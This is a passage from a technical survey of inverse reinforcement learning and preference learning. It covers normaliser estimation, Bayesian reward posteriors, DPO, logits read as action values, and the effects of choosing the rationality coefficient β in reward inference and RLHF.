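Suppose the sampler picks each of the commuter's roads with probability one third. For values of (2, 1, 0), the ratio is 22.2 if it draws the motorway, 8.2 for the main road and 3 for the river road. The three ratios average to the correct 11.1, but each is a poor estimate on its own. If the sampler instead drew each road with its softmax probability, the ratio would always be 11.1, so one sample would be enough. The ideal sampler is therefore the choice model itself, which the program cannot sample from directly without solving the original problem.

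*Guided Cost Learning* (2016) approaches this ideal in stages. Its algorithm alternates between improving the reward function using the current samples and using reinforcement learning to train the sampler towards paths that the new reward function scores highly, while keeping the samples varied. In robotics, the samples can be movements of the physical robot. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) describes a safeguard for the early stages, when the sampler may never produce anything like a demonstration. It pools the demonstrations with the samples and computes the ratios as though half the paths came from each source.

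Even a good sampler leaves a bias. The average of the ratios equals Z in expectation, but the likelihood contains log Z, and the log of a noisy average tends to fall below the log of the true value. With the uniform sampler and one draw per estimate, the estimates of log Z for (2, 1, 0) average 2.10 instead of 2.41, so the motorway's probability appears to be 0.91 instead of 0.67. For (2, 2, 2), every draw gives the same ratio and there is no bias. The procedure therefore overstates the likelihood of reward functions that spread the options' values widely. For (2, 1, 0), the bias shrinks from 0.31 with one sample to about 0.03 with ten, but the rewards of long paths can vary so much that thousands of samples may not be enough. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists as a drawback of earlier neural-network methods that they need long demonstrations, many sampled paths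 and many rounds of training.

### Adversarial training

A program can also learn log Z as part of a classification problem. A generator produces behaviour, and a discriminator tries to tell it from the recorded behaviour. If a person takes an option with probability p and the generator takes it with probability q, the best possible discriminator assigns a probability of p / (p + q) that a given example came from the person. Now restrict the discriminator to the form

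D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + q),

where f is a learned score. The best discriminator of this form has exp(f) = p. Under the softmax rule, that means f = β × V − log Z.

With a commuter who values the roads at (2, 1, 0) and a generator that picks roads at random, the ideal scores are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Each is the road's true value minus log Z, which is 2.41, so the program has recovered the differences in value without computing Z. The generator then learns to choose roads that the discriminator classifies as the commuter's choices, until its frequencies match the commuter's and the discriminator does no better than chance.

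Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a practical method. The rewards it learned remained useful after the environment's dynamics changed, and it greatly outperformed earlier methods in those tests. However, f estimates the right quantity only if the discriminator is close to its optimum, and the generator keeps changing the problem the discriminator has to solve.

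### Sampling over rewards

The methods described so far return a single reward function. To know how uncertain that answer is, an observer needs the posterior over reward functions. The usual way to sample from it is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which works as follows.

1. Start with some reward function R.
2. Propose a nearby alternative R′.
3. Calculate the ratio of the posterior of R′ to the posterior of R.
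4. Move to R′ if the ratio is at least 1. Otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio.
5. Record the current reward function and repeat.

Over many rounds, the algorithm visits each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability. P(choice) cancels in the third step, so samplers can ignore it, but Z(R) and Z(R′) remain.

Ramachandran and Amir's version, PolicyWalk, applies the algorithm to action values, so the sum at each step covers only the available actions, perhaps four or five. The heavy computation is now in finding Q*, since each proposed reward function requires solving a new planning problem. PolicyWalk reduces this work by storing the best policy for the current reward. While that policy remains the best, the action values are weighted sums of the rewards and easy to update. When the best policy changes, a few rounds of replanning are usually enough.

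Hoegerman and Losey borrowed a method from statistics, double Metropolis–Hastings, which removes Z(R) as well. After proposing R′, the algorithm draws an imaginary choice y from the choice model for R′. For one real choice x and equal priors, it then uses the ratio

exp(β × [R′(x) − R(x) + R(y) − R′(y)]).

The real choice contributes Z(R) / Z(R′), the imaginary one contributes Z(R′) / Z(R), and the two cancel.

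Suppose the commuter took the motorway, the current candidate is (2, 1, 0) and the proposal is (2, 2, 2). The exact ratio of the proposal's likelihood to the current candidate's is 0.333 / 0.665, or 0.50. Under the proposal, the imaginary trip is equally likely to use any road, and the algorithm's estimate of this ratio is 1 if the trip uses the motorway, 0.37 for the main road and 0.14 for the river road. These estimates average 0.50, so the algorithm accepts the move exactly as often as it should, without calculating either normaliser. In realistic problems, it has to draw the imaginary path approximately, using a second, inner round of sampling. In the cup example, this made each run about 20% slower than the alternatives.

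In simulations of pushing a box, closing a door and pouring coffee, the double method estimated rewards most accurately, and ignoring the normaliser was the least accurate. Each task had 100 simulated people, who each gave three demonstrations. They followed the assumed softmax rule, so the simulations test how good the calculation is, not whether real people choose this way. A further study, in which ten people physically corrected a robot's movements, gave similar results. Inference also improved when the robot accounted for people building each correction on the last, instead of treating the corrections as separate choices. Most of the ten had used robots before, and the researchers told them what to teach.

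### Starting from action values

Much of the expense in PolicyWalk comes from working in the hard direction. Going from rewards to action values means solving a planning problem. Going back takes one step, because the Bellman equation rearranges to

R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V*(s′).

For example, the commuter's main road had an action value of 1 and an average continuation value of 2. With γ = 0.9, its immediate reward is 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, the same reward that example started with.

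*IQ-Learn* (2021) applies this to soft action values. For a fixed policy, each soft Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward function, so a program can search over Q-functions and convert the result to a reward function at the end. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) separates the stages completely. It estimates the soft action values, calibrates them and then trains a network to predict the rewards that the Bellman equation implies. Both methods produce a single estimate of the reward function.

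*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) introduced ValueWalk, a method for estimating a full posterior over rewards. It proposes a set of action values, uses them directly in the likelihood, converts them to rewards in one step and checks those rewards against the prior. A correction factor accounts for the change from rewards to action values, though leaving it out made little difference in practice. Because the calculation requires no planning, ValueWalk can also compute gradients and use them to propose larger, better-aimed moves.

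On small grids, ValueWalk and PolicyWalk produced matching posteriors, but their speeds diverged as the grids grew. The table shows the seconds each method needed per effectively independent sample.

| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.9 | 9 | 246 |
| PolicyWalk with gradients | 0.8 | 4.2 | 18 |
| ValueWalk | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The posterior also showed an ambiguity that a single estimate would hide. In the nine-state grid, the expert headed for a goal that ended the task. The data fitted a positive reward at the goal, but also a mildly negative one if rewards in the other states were low enough to make ending the task worthwhile.

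ValueWalk is still slow on harder problems. It took 2 to 19 hours on three simulated control tasks, including landing a spacecraft, while AVRIL, an earlier method by Alex Chan and Mihaela van der Schaar, took one to five minutes. AVRIL uses variational inference, which assumes a simple shape for the posterior and adjusts it to fit. It learns a distribution over rewards and a single estimate of the action values, with a penalty for violating the Bellman equation.

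QVIRL, a 2026 method by Bajgar and colleagues, combines variational inference with ValueWalk's approach of computing rewards from action values. A neural network gives each action value a normal distribution and estimates how strongly the values are correlated. The network is trained to make the demonstrations probable, with a penalty for moving the implied rewards far from the prior. Two steps in this calculation have no exact formula.

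The Bellman equation needs the highest action value in the next state, and the maximum of several normal variables is not normal. QVIRL uses an approximation that Charles Clark published in 1961. It takes two actions at a time, finds the mean and variance of the larger value, treats that value as normal and compares it with the value of the next action. For two independent normal values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the larger has a mean of 0.56. A simpler version uses the distribution of the action with the highest mean, which would give 0 in this example. This would undervalue the next state and so overstate the present reward, but Bajgar and colleagues found that the simpler version also worked well in most cases.

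The likelihood needs the average of the softmax rule over all the action values that the network considers possible. QVIRL approximates this by shrinking each difference between two actions' mean values, dividing it by

√(1 + 3 × β² × σ² / π²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the difference. If two actions differ by 1 on average and β = 1, the better one has a probability of 0.73 when the values are certain, 0.71 when σ = 1 and 0.63 when σ = 3. Uncertainty about the values makes the predicted choices look noisier.

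Bajgar and colleagues tested the result on 100 random grids with 64 states, with five demonstrations of five steps each, and used ValueWalk's samples as the reference.

| Method | True rewards inside the 90% interval | Distance from the reference posterior | Performance of the learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 0 | 75.4 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 0.486 | 70.8 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | 1.704 | −22.2 |

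In the last column, random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour scores 100. QVIRL's stated uncertainty is about right, but AVRIL's is much too low. AVRIL also depends heavily on the weight of its penalty. On a nine-state grid, raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.5 removed almost all the uncertainty, while lowering it to 0.1 left the posterior close to the prior. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) extends AVRIL's approach to learn from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops together, and reports better results than from any one type of feedback. It keeps the same kind of weighted penalty, so its uncertainty estimates deserve similar scrutiny.

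QVIRL also learned from the raw screen images of two Atari games, which no Bayesian method had done before. It scored lower than IQ-Learn in both Pong (19.7 against 20.0) and Space Invaders (701 against 740), but predicted the expert's held-out actions much better. These tests favoured QVIRL because the simulated experts chose by softmax and QVIRL was given their true β.

### Comparisons need only two terms

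Researchers can avoid the long sum altogether by choosing what to ask. If someone compares two paths, the Bradley–Terry model applies, and its normaliser has only two terms however many other paths exist. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that with linear rewards this is logistic regression on the difference between the two options' features, which any statistics package can fit. The gradient becomes

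β × (1 − P(chosen)) × (f(chosen) − f(rejected)),

so answers that the model already predicts confidently barely move the weights, and surprising answers move them most.

Comparing two options makes the normaliser easy to compute, but each comparison conveys at most one bit, much less than a demonstration can. For written answers, where the full sum would have more than 10^500 terms, a known choice set of two is still a large practical advantage.

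### Direct preference optimisation

A normaliser returns when developers use the learned reward to train a language model. They usually want answers that score highly without straying far from those of a reference model π_ref, which is the model before this stage of training. For each prompt x, they look for the policy π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − τ × average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)),

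where y is an answer drawn from π, r is the reward and τ sets the price of straying. This is Ortega and Braun's trade-off, with the reference model in the role of habit and τ in place of 1/β. (Papers on this subject usually write β for τ, although it acts as a temperature.) The solution is therefore

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / τ) / Z(x),

and Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt. The standard approach leaves it uncalculated and improves the policy by reinforcement learning.

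*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way round both the sum and the reinforcement learning. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = τ × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + τ × log Z(x).

The last term depends on the prompt but not on the answer. For two answers to the same prompt it is identical, and subtracting one reward from the other removes it:

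r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = τ × [log(π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)) − log(π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x))].

The Bradley–Terry model depends only on this difference. If we call the right-hand side Δ and set the rater's rationality coefficient to 1, the rater prefers y₁ with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)). The program adjusts the language model directly to make the recorded preferences probable. It needs only the probabilities that the two models assign to the two answers, which are easy to compute.

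For example, suppose τ = 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other. Then Δ = 0.1 × log 4 = 0.14, and the predicted chance that the rater prefers the first of these answers is 53%. To predict 73%, training would have to change the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by a factor of about 22,000. A small τ therefore lets the policy move far from the reference model to explain even moderate preferences.

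Searching over policies instead of rewards loses nothing in principle. Any policy that assigns probability only to answers the reference model could produce is the exact solution for at least one reward function, τ × log(π / π_ref), for which Z(x) is 1. In the original experiments, the method matched or outperformed existing methods with almost no tuning. *Direct Preference Optimization* left open how well the policy performs on unfamiliar prompts compared with one trained on an explicit reward function. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the approach with making training much simpler and more stable.

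Because τ × log Z(x) is unknown, we can't recover the full reward function from the trained model. The model gives the difference in reward between two answers to the same question, but not whether a good answer to one question has a higher reward than a good answer to another. τ × log Z(x) also doesn't cancel when a rater labels a single answer, because there is no second reward to subtract.

### Reading a language model's logits as action values

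To choose each token, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities with a softmax. If writing is treated as a sequence of decisions in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, the logits have the same role in the softmax as soft action values with β = 1. Several recent papers argue that the logits are soft action values, and that any trained model therefore already defines a reward function.

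*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the result and its assumptions. The training text must consist of near-optimal demonstrations, and each token must lead to a definite next state, which is true of writing. Training a model to predict the next token then solves the same problem as a form of inverse reinforcement learning. One Bellman step recovers what the survey calls the endogenous reward:

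r(s, a) = logit(s, a) − log Σ exp(logit(s′, b)),

where s′ is the text with token a added and the sum runs over possible next tokens. The sum is short enough to compute, because it covers one vocabulary and not all possible continuations.

*Beyond Imitation* (2025) reaches a closely related result for a model fine-tuned on demonstrations. Each token leads to a definite next state, so the soft model without discounting gives whole answers the same probabilities as the path model. For a given prompt, an answer's total reward is therefore its log-probability plus a constant. If the demonstrators gave one answer 1% of the time and another 0.01% of the time, the first answer's reward is higher by log 100, or about 4.6. This would be sensible if the demonstrators were experts who wrote better answers more often, but it is much less sensible for text from the open internet, where a popular misconception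 may appear far more often than its correction. The derivation is sound, but the link between the logits and anything worth wanting depends almost entirely on the assumption that the writers were near-optimal. *LC-ERD* (2026) goes further and interprets the reward in a pre-trained model's logits as a measure of logical consistency. The mathematics shows only that the reward explains the text's frequencies, which depend on many things besides consistency.

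The probabilities also don't determine a unique reward for each token. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that setting the reward equal to log π(a | s) always fits the data. Exponentiating these rewards gives the probabilities, which add up to 1, so the log-normaliser is zero in every state and future values drop out of the equations. A different reward function that includes future payoffs can predict exactly the same choices.

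*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* argues that, in practice, rewards taken from a text-generating model's own probabilities mix the quality of a token with the model's tendencies, including bad ones. The survey describes an alternative called Q-RM, which trains a separate model on people's preferences to estimate the action value of each token. That model does not generate text, so its scores need not also serve as probabilities for choosing the next token.

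## The rationality coefficient: meaning, fitting and the cost of errors

In their tests of QVIRL, Bajgar and colleagues gave the program the β that their simulated experts actually used. For a real person, β is unknown and cannot be inferred from choices alone, because the softmax rule uses it only to multiply the values. A commuter with values of (2, 1, 0) and β = 3 therefore uses each road exactly as often as one with values of (6, 3, 0) and β = 1, and further observation cannot distinguish them. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), which infers the goals of competing players, describes the two explanations as a highly rational player with little at stake and a highly irrational one with a lot at stake.

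A value of β is therefore meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards. Bajgar and colleagues simulated experts with β = 3 for landing a spacecraft and β = 5 for driving on a highway. The driver's higher β does not make it more reliable, because a successful landing earns a bonus of 100 while a whole highway drive earns at most 30.

The product of β and the reward is enough for many purposes. It predicts further choices of the same kind, and the best plan is the same whether the values are (2, 1, 0) or (6, 3, 0). The scale of the reward matters when a system adds up several people's rewards, weighs a reward against a fixed penalty or judges how careful someone is.

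Choices can also show the ratio of two β values when neither value is known. Suppose two raters share a reward function, and one prefers answer A to answer B 73% of the time while the other prefers it 88% of the time. Their log-odds are 1 and 2, so the second rater's β is twice the first's. The same reasoning applies to one person who gives two kinds of feedback.

### The other β in language model training

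In papers on direct preference optimisation, β is what the previous section called τ, the weight of the penalty for straying from the reference model. Developers choose that weight, but they can be wrong about the rationality coefficient because it describes the raters.

The two quantities meet in the previous section's formula for comparisons, which set the raters' coefficient to 1. With any other β, raters prefer the first answer with probability

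1 / (1 + exp(−β × τ × L)),

where L is the log of how much training has raised that answer's probability relative to the other's.

With τ = 0.1 and β = 1, the relative probability must change by a factor of about 22,000 to explain a 73% preference. Doubling β to 2 cuts that factor to about 150, because more reliable raters would show the same preference for a smaller difference in reward. Doubling τ instead would have the same effect on the trained model, but for a different reason.

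In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026), the reward model has a β between 0 and 1 for each comparison, while a separate setting named "beta", fixed at 0.04, keeps the language model close to its starting point.

### Setting, calibrating or inferring β

The simplest option is to set β to 1, which is the same as leaving it out. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) writes the Bradley–Terry model this way. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that the comparisons determine the scores of a fixed set of items up to an additive constant, as long as chains of wins link every item to every other.

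Setting β to 1 does no harm if the fitted rewards can be any size, since more careful raters just lead to larger fitted rewards. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, set β to 1 when they inferred how a language model moving through a grid valued each position. Other settings changed the scale of the values but not the main result, which was that the model's actions fitted its inferred beliefs and values better after it had reasoned.

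Setting β to 1 becomes a real assumption when something else limits the size of the rewards, such as a prior or a rule that the weights have length 1. Under that rule, if two options' features are a distance of 1 apart, the model can't give either option a probability above 73%, whatever the weights. Someone who always gets such choices right will look noisier than they are.

β can also be calibrated on choices made under a known reward function. Ghosal and colleagues told people which reward function to pursue, recorded their choices and found the β that made those choices most probable. At this β, the average value the model predicts equals the average value the person obtained. Suppose someone is told to treat the motorway as worth 2, the river road as worth 0 and the third road as worth 1, and takes the motorway on four days and the river road on one. Their average is 1.6, which gives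 β = 1.06. Taking the motorway on all five days would make the estimate infinite, so a short calibration needs an upper limit or a prior on β.

Calibration depends on people adopting the goal they are given and later pursuing their own goals just as carefully. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that this may be difficult outside the laboratory, and they used the method mainly to find out how much a good estimate of β helps.

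A researcher can also infer β and the reward together by fixing the scale of the reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the data determine only the product of β and each weight. If the fitted products are 1.5 and −2, requiring the weight vector to have length 1 gives β = 2.5 and weights of 0.6 and −0.8. But this split is partly a matter of convention, because measuring a feature in kilometres instead of miles would change β.

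Money provides a more meaningful scale. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) estimates a separate β for each person from choices between options with different payments. Suppose a commuter prefers the motorway to the main road 73% of the time, and a £1 payment for taking the main road reduces this to 50%. The payment moved the log-odds from 1 to 0, so β is 1 per pound and the motorway is worth £1 more than the main road. If the payment had reduced the figure to 27%, β would be 2 per pound and the motorway would be worth 50p more. This method assumes that value rises in proportion to money and that a pound matters equally to everyone whose rewards are compared.

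### Fitted β against a default of 1

Ghosal and colleagues have made the most detailed study of how a wrong β harms reward inference. In their simulations, a marker moved across a ten-by-ten grid of tiles in four colours, towards a goal in one corner. The reward function gave each colour a score, and the four scores formed a vector of length 1, which fixed the scale of the rewards and so gave β a definite meaning. They calculated the exact posterior over 1,000 candidate reward functions.

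The simulated people gave demonstrations, comparisons or emergency stops. For an emergency stop, the person saw the robot's planned path and chose when to halt the robot, so the choice set contained every possible stopping time. The researchers fitted β to 20 pieces of feedback, five for each of four known reward functions. They then inferred an unknown reward function from five new pieces of feedback, using the fitted β, a default of 1 or the true β.

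A regret of 0 means that the learned reward function led to the best possible behaviour, and a regret of 1 means that it did no better than random behaviour. When the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted β led to much lower regret than the default β and about the same regret as the true β. The average error in the fitted β was only 0.05 to 0.06 for each type of feedback. The simulated people followed the softmax rule exactly, which made β unusually easy to estimate.

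### Is it safer to guess low?

The default of 1 did much more harm when the true β was below 1 than when it was above. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise researchers who cannot estimate β well to err on the low side. The table shows why this is often sensible by extending the first section's example of the commuter's week to more values of β. It gives the probability that the commuter is hurried rather than scenic or indifferent.

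| Assumed β | After five days on the motorway | After four days on the motorway and one on the river road |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 72% |
| 1 | 97% | 81% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 99.6% | Almost 0% |

If the commuter really is hurried, a low β makes the observer somewhat too cautious after a perfect week. A high β improves the inference only slightly after a perfect week, but it makes the observer confidently wrong after a single slip.

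Ghosal and colleagues support their advice with three propositions. In Proposition 1, they claim that if a person always chooses optimally, the true reward function is a best fit whatever β the robot assumes. If this were true, assuming a low β would do no harm when the person is a perfect chooser. However, in their proof they compare only the numerators of the softmax rule and ignore the normaliser, which differs between reward functions.

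A small example shows that the proposition is false. Suppose a person chooses between two roads, one of which is better by 1 unit on both speed and scenery. The person cares only about speed, so the true weights are (1, 0), and they choose the better road. With β = 1, the true weights give this choice a likelihood of 0.73. Equal weights of length 1, about 0.71 each, raise the difference in value to 1.41 and the likelihood to 0.80, so they fit the choice better than the true weights do. If the person makes the same choice ten times, the likelihood of the data is 2.6 times as high under equal weights. A robot using equal weights would then reject a road that was better by 1 on speed but worse by 2 on scenery, although the person would choose it.

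The low β causes the error in this case. With β = 10, both likelihoods are almost exactly 1, and the data barely favour equal weights over the true weights. A more varied set of questions can weaken or remove the bias, but a low β can make the inference less accurate even when the person chooses perfectly.

Proposition 2 states that the robot becomes more confident as β rises, but the proof only establishes what happens at the extremes. At β = 0 the robot learns nothing from the choice, and as β grows without limit it rules out every reward function under which the choice was a mistake. In between, confidence can fall as β rises. Suppose two candidate reward functions both favour the chosen road, one by 1 and the other by 0.1. The posterior is 50–50 at β = 0 and about 61–39 at β = 5, then moves back towards 50–50 as β grows further. The proposition still explains why a high β is dangerous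 with a fallible person, since the robot may rule out the true reward function.

Proposition 3 correctly bounds the likelihood of mistakes. A choice that loses value under the true reward function has a likelihood of at most exp(−β × loss) under that function. For the commuter's river trip, which loses 2, the bound is 0.14 at β = 1, 0.0025 at β = 3 and 0.00005 at β = 5.

The simulations support this part of the argument. When the simulated people were short-sighted, lowering the default β from 1 to 0.5 brought the results closer to those from the fitted β, while raising it to 5 made them worse. When the default was too low, regret hardly changed, but the inferred scores were further from the true ones. A low guess may therefore be good enough for planning in the same environment without accurately showing what the person wants.

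Bajgar and colleagues tested the same question with QVIRL in 2026. They chose four values of β that produced behaviour ranging from random to optimal, then trained QVIRL with each value on demonstrations from each kind of expert. They repeated this with 30 random seeds and with 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations, and compared the probabilities that the learner and the expert gave to the best action. With little data, QVIRL did best when it assumed a β below the true one. The effect of a wrong β changed with the number of demonstrations, but overall a slight underestimate seemed better than an overestimate.

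This supports guessing β slightly low when data are scarce, but it does not justify a very low guess. The test measured predicted actions, so it does not show that a low β makes the inferred rewards more accurate.

### Systematic errors and a fitted β

People also make systematic errors. Ghosal and colleagues modelled three such biases by changing how simulated people valued the future, then had them choose by softmax over the distorted values with β = 1.

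| Bias | What the simulated person did | Did fitting β reduce regret from demonstrations? |
|---|---|---|
| Myopia | Discounted future rewards too heavily | Yes |
| Extremal | Judged a path largely by its most rewarding moment | Yes |
| Optimism or pessimism | Overestimated the chance of good outcomes, or of bad ones | No |

For people with both myopia and the extremal bias, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 when the program was given the exact biases. A lower β probably helped because it made the program's inferences less certain when the softmax rule explained the behaviour badly. In many other cases, regret was still much higher with a fitted β than with the exact bias.

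A fitted β is useful only if it carries over from the calibration rewards to the unknown one. The fitted value varied little between reward functions for myopic people, but much more for optimists. Under extreme optimism, the softmax rule did not come close to reproducing the behaviour with any reward function.

A good fit is not enough to infer rewards accurately either. When people were extremely myopic, the softmax rule reproduced their behaviour well and the fitted β was stable, but the program still did worse than one that modelled the bias. These people planned so little ahead that all the candidate reward functions explained their behaviour almost equally well, and no value of β could supply the missing information.

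The benefit of fitting β also depended on the type of feedback. It was substantial for comparisons by moderately myopic people, but slight and not significant for emergency stops. On a simulated three-lane road with other cars, fitting β again helped with myopia and the extremal bias.

### Choosing what to ask

When a robot can choose which kind of feedback to request, β affects both which question it asks and how it interprets the answer. Ghosal and colleagues had the robot request the feedback it expected to reduce its uncertainty most.

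A demonstration can reveal more than a comparison because it is a choice among all possible paths. Demonstrations were more informative when β was high, but comparisons were more informative when β was low, even with the same β for both. A noisy demonstrator often produces one of the many paths that reveal little about the reward, whereas a comparison can present only two paths, selected to be informative. Jeon and colleagues' finding that demonstrations are best early on therefore depends on how reliable the demonstrator is. Comparisons have a limitation too, because if the reward has many unknown parts, the robot may ask about the wrong one.

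The researchers then set the true β to 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for emergency stops, while the default was 1 for all three. Knowing the true values helped mainly by letting the robot ask better questions. With the default, the robot greatly underestimated how useful comparisons were, so setting β too low did real harm in this case.

In another test, the default β was 10, and the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for emergency stops. The robot sensibly requested mostly demonstrations whether it used the default or the true values, but with the default it trusted them far too much. Knowing the right β in this test mattered mainly for interpreting the feedback.

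### The study with seven people

Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people, aged 21 to 58, in the same kind of grid. Each participant gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers deliberately made demonstrations hard by having the marker move six times a second and keep sliding in its last direction unless the participant pressed a key. For comparisons, participants had unlimited time and could see how long each path spent on each colour.

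For each reward function, the program fitted β to the participant's feedback on the other four and then tried to infer the one left out. The researchers compared the fitted β with a default of 1 in the resulting 35 trials.

| Feedback | Result of fitting β | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Better | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | No significant difference | 0.34 |
| Robot chose between the two | Better | 0.0001 |

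Participants answered the comparisons almost perfectly, so the default was probably too low for them, but it did no measurable harm. The largest benefit came when the robot could recognise that demonstrations were unreliable and ask for comparisons.

The study is encouraging but small, with 35 trials from only seven people. Its awkward controls also guaranteed a large difference between the two kinds of feedback. The researchers assigned the scores that participants pursued, so the study did not test whether a β calibrated on an assigned goal also fits a person's own goals.

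### Letting β vary between people, states and features

Using one β for each type of feedback still means treating every demonstration as equally reliable. A natural extension gives each person their own β. If people share a reward function, we can infer the ratios between their βs from their choices, as with the two raters above, but if their rewards may differ, we can't distinguish a rater with strong preferences from a careful one.

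Giving each demonstrator a separate β does not solve every problem with imperfect demonstrators. Kim and colleagues showed that the maximum entropy method could keep a fixed error even though it gave each demonstrator a β based on how far they fell short of the best behaviour. Their alternative has no β, but it still needs a scale for the rewards. They require the rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1, because a shortfall of at most 0.1 is meaningless without a scale.

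Reliability may also depend on the situation, since a driver can be expert on motorways but poor at roundabouts. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces β with a function of the state, β(s), so each state contributes β(s) × R(s) to the value of a path. A single β leaves only the overall scale of the reward unknown, but a state-dependent β can also obscure how rewards compare between states. For example, a driver who ignores the scenery by the river may not care about it, or may care but choose carelessly there.

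Lerner tries to separate β from the reward by observing several people who share a goal and by treating both quantities as weighted sums of features. The reward is then the part that stays the same from person to person. Without some structure like this, observing several people would not be enough, because doubling the reward in one state and halving everyone's β there would leave all the predictions unchanged. Lerner did not complete the planned experiments, but a preliminary check in a grid recovered the parameters of simulated people who followed the model.

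*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) gives every feature its own β in each comparison. A value of zero means the person ignored the feature. If a robot asks someone to compare two paths and expects them to look only at the distance from a laptop, it can set the β for speed to zero and avoid drawing conclusions about speed. The robot sets these values before asking, so they are assumptions about attention rather than estimates. If the person did consider speed, the robot will wrongly attribute the effect of speed to distance from the laptop.

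### A different β for each comparison

Horter and colleagues set β separately for each comparison according to how likely a cognitive bias is to have influenced the answer. One of their examples is the Linda problem, in which people read about a politically active woman and often judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This judgment must be wrong, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

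A language model acts as a judge and estimates D, the probability that the chosen answer reflects a bias. The formula for β is then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D))),

where θ is the value of D at which β equals one half, and k sets how sharply β falls around that point. In the larger experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.4. A comparison with D = 0.2 therefore has a β of 0.998, while one with D = 0.6 has a β of 0.002. The formula works almost like a switch.

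The judge rates the chosen answer rather than the question. Someone who avoids the trap in the Linda problem has given especially useful feedback, and a low β for every answer to that question would give it too little weight. In a test on the smaller dataset, using only the judge's rating of the question gave an accuracy of 9.4%, about the same as with no adjustment.

The researchers used two datasets of multiple-choice questions designed to provoke biases. BRU has 205 questions covering eight biases, and CogBias has about 29,000 covering 29 biases after they removed stereotyping. They turned each question into a choice between a correct answer and a biased one, and simulated raters who usually preferred the biased answer. They trained a reward model on these preferences and used it to fine-tune Mistral-7B, a small language model.

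| Correct to biased preferences in the CogBias training data | Correct answers with β = 1 | Correct answers with varying β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before fine-tuning, the model answered 42.4% correctly. On BRU, with three biased preferences for each correct one, the method reached 49.2%, compared with 9–10% for fixed β. It beat the original model there by 8.3 points, but with only 21 test questions this difference was not significant. Another language model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 45.8% to 60.0% on CogBias. Scores on a general test of truthfulness did not fall significantly.

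The researchers also tried fixed values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and random values, and all did about as badly as β = 1. The fixed values failed because β is linked to the reward scale. If three quarters of the preferences favour the biased answer, a constant β changes how large the reward difference must be, but not which answer has the higher reward.

Horter and colleagues describe β as a weight on each comparison, but they put it inside the logistic function, which is not the same as weighting the loss. Let d be the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected answer's. The two losses for a comparison are

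β inside the logistic: −log(1 / (1 + exp(−β × d)))

weight w on the loss: −w × log(1 / (1 + exp(−d))).

Training increases the reward difference d with a force of β / (1 + exp(β × d)) if the comparison has a rationality coefficient β, and w / (1 + exp(d)) if its loss has a weight w instead. If β and w are both 0.05, the forces are equal when d = 0, but when d = 5 they are 0.022 and 0.0003. A low weight makes the comparison count for less, whereas a low β means that the person was noisy, so a given pattern of preferences implies a larger difference in reward. With a low β, training therefore continues to push the rewards apart long after the model agrees with the comparison.

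The next table shows the best-fitting reward difference for one question, where three preferences favoured the biased answer and one favoured the correct answer. A positive number means the correct answer has the higher reward.

| Treatment of the four preferences | β inside the logistic | Weight on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for all four | −1.10 | −1.10 |
| 0.05 for all four | −21.97 | −1.10 |
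| 0.05 for the three biased, 1 for the correct one | 2.45 | 1.90 |

Both methods favour the correct answer once the biased preferences have a β or weight below one third. A low weight on all four preferences would leave the best fit unchanged, but if the judge gave them all a low β, the model would fit a much larger reward difference in the wrong direction. In practice, limited training would stop the difference from growing so large.

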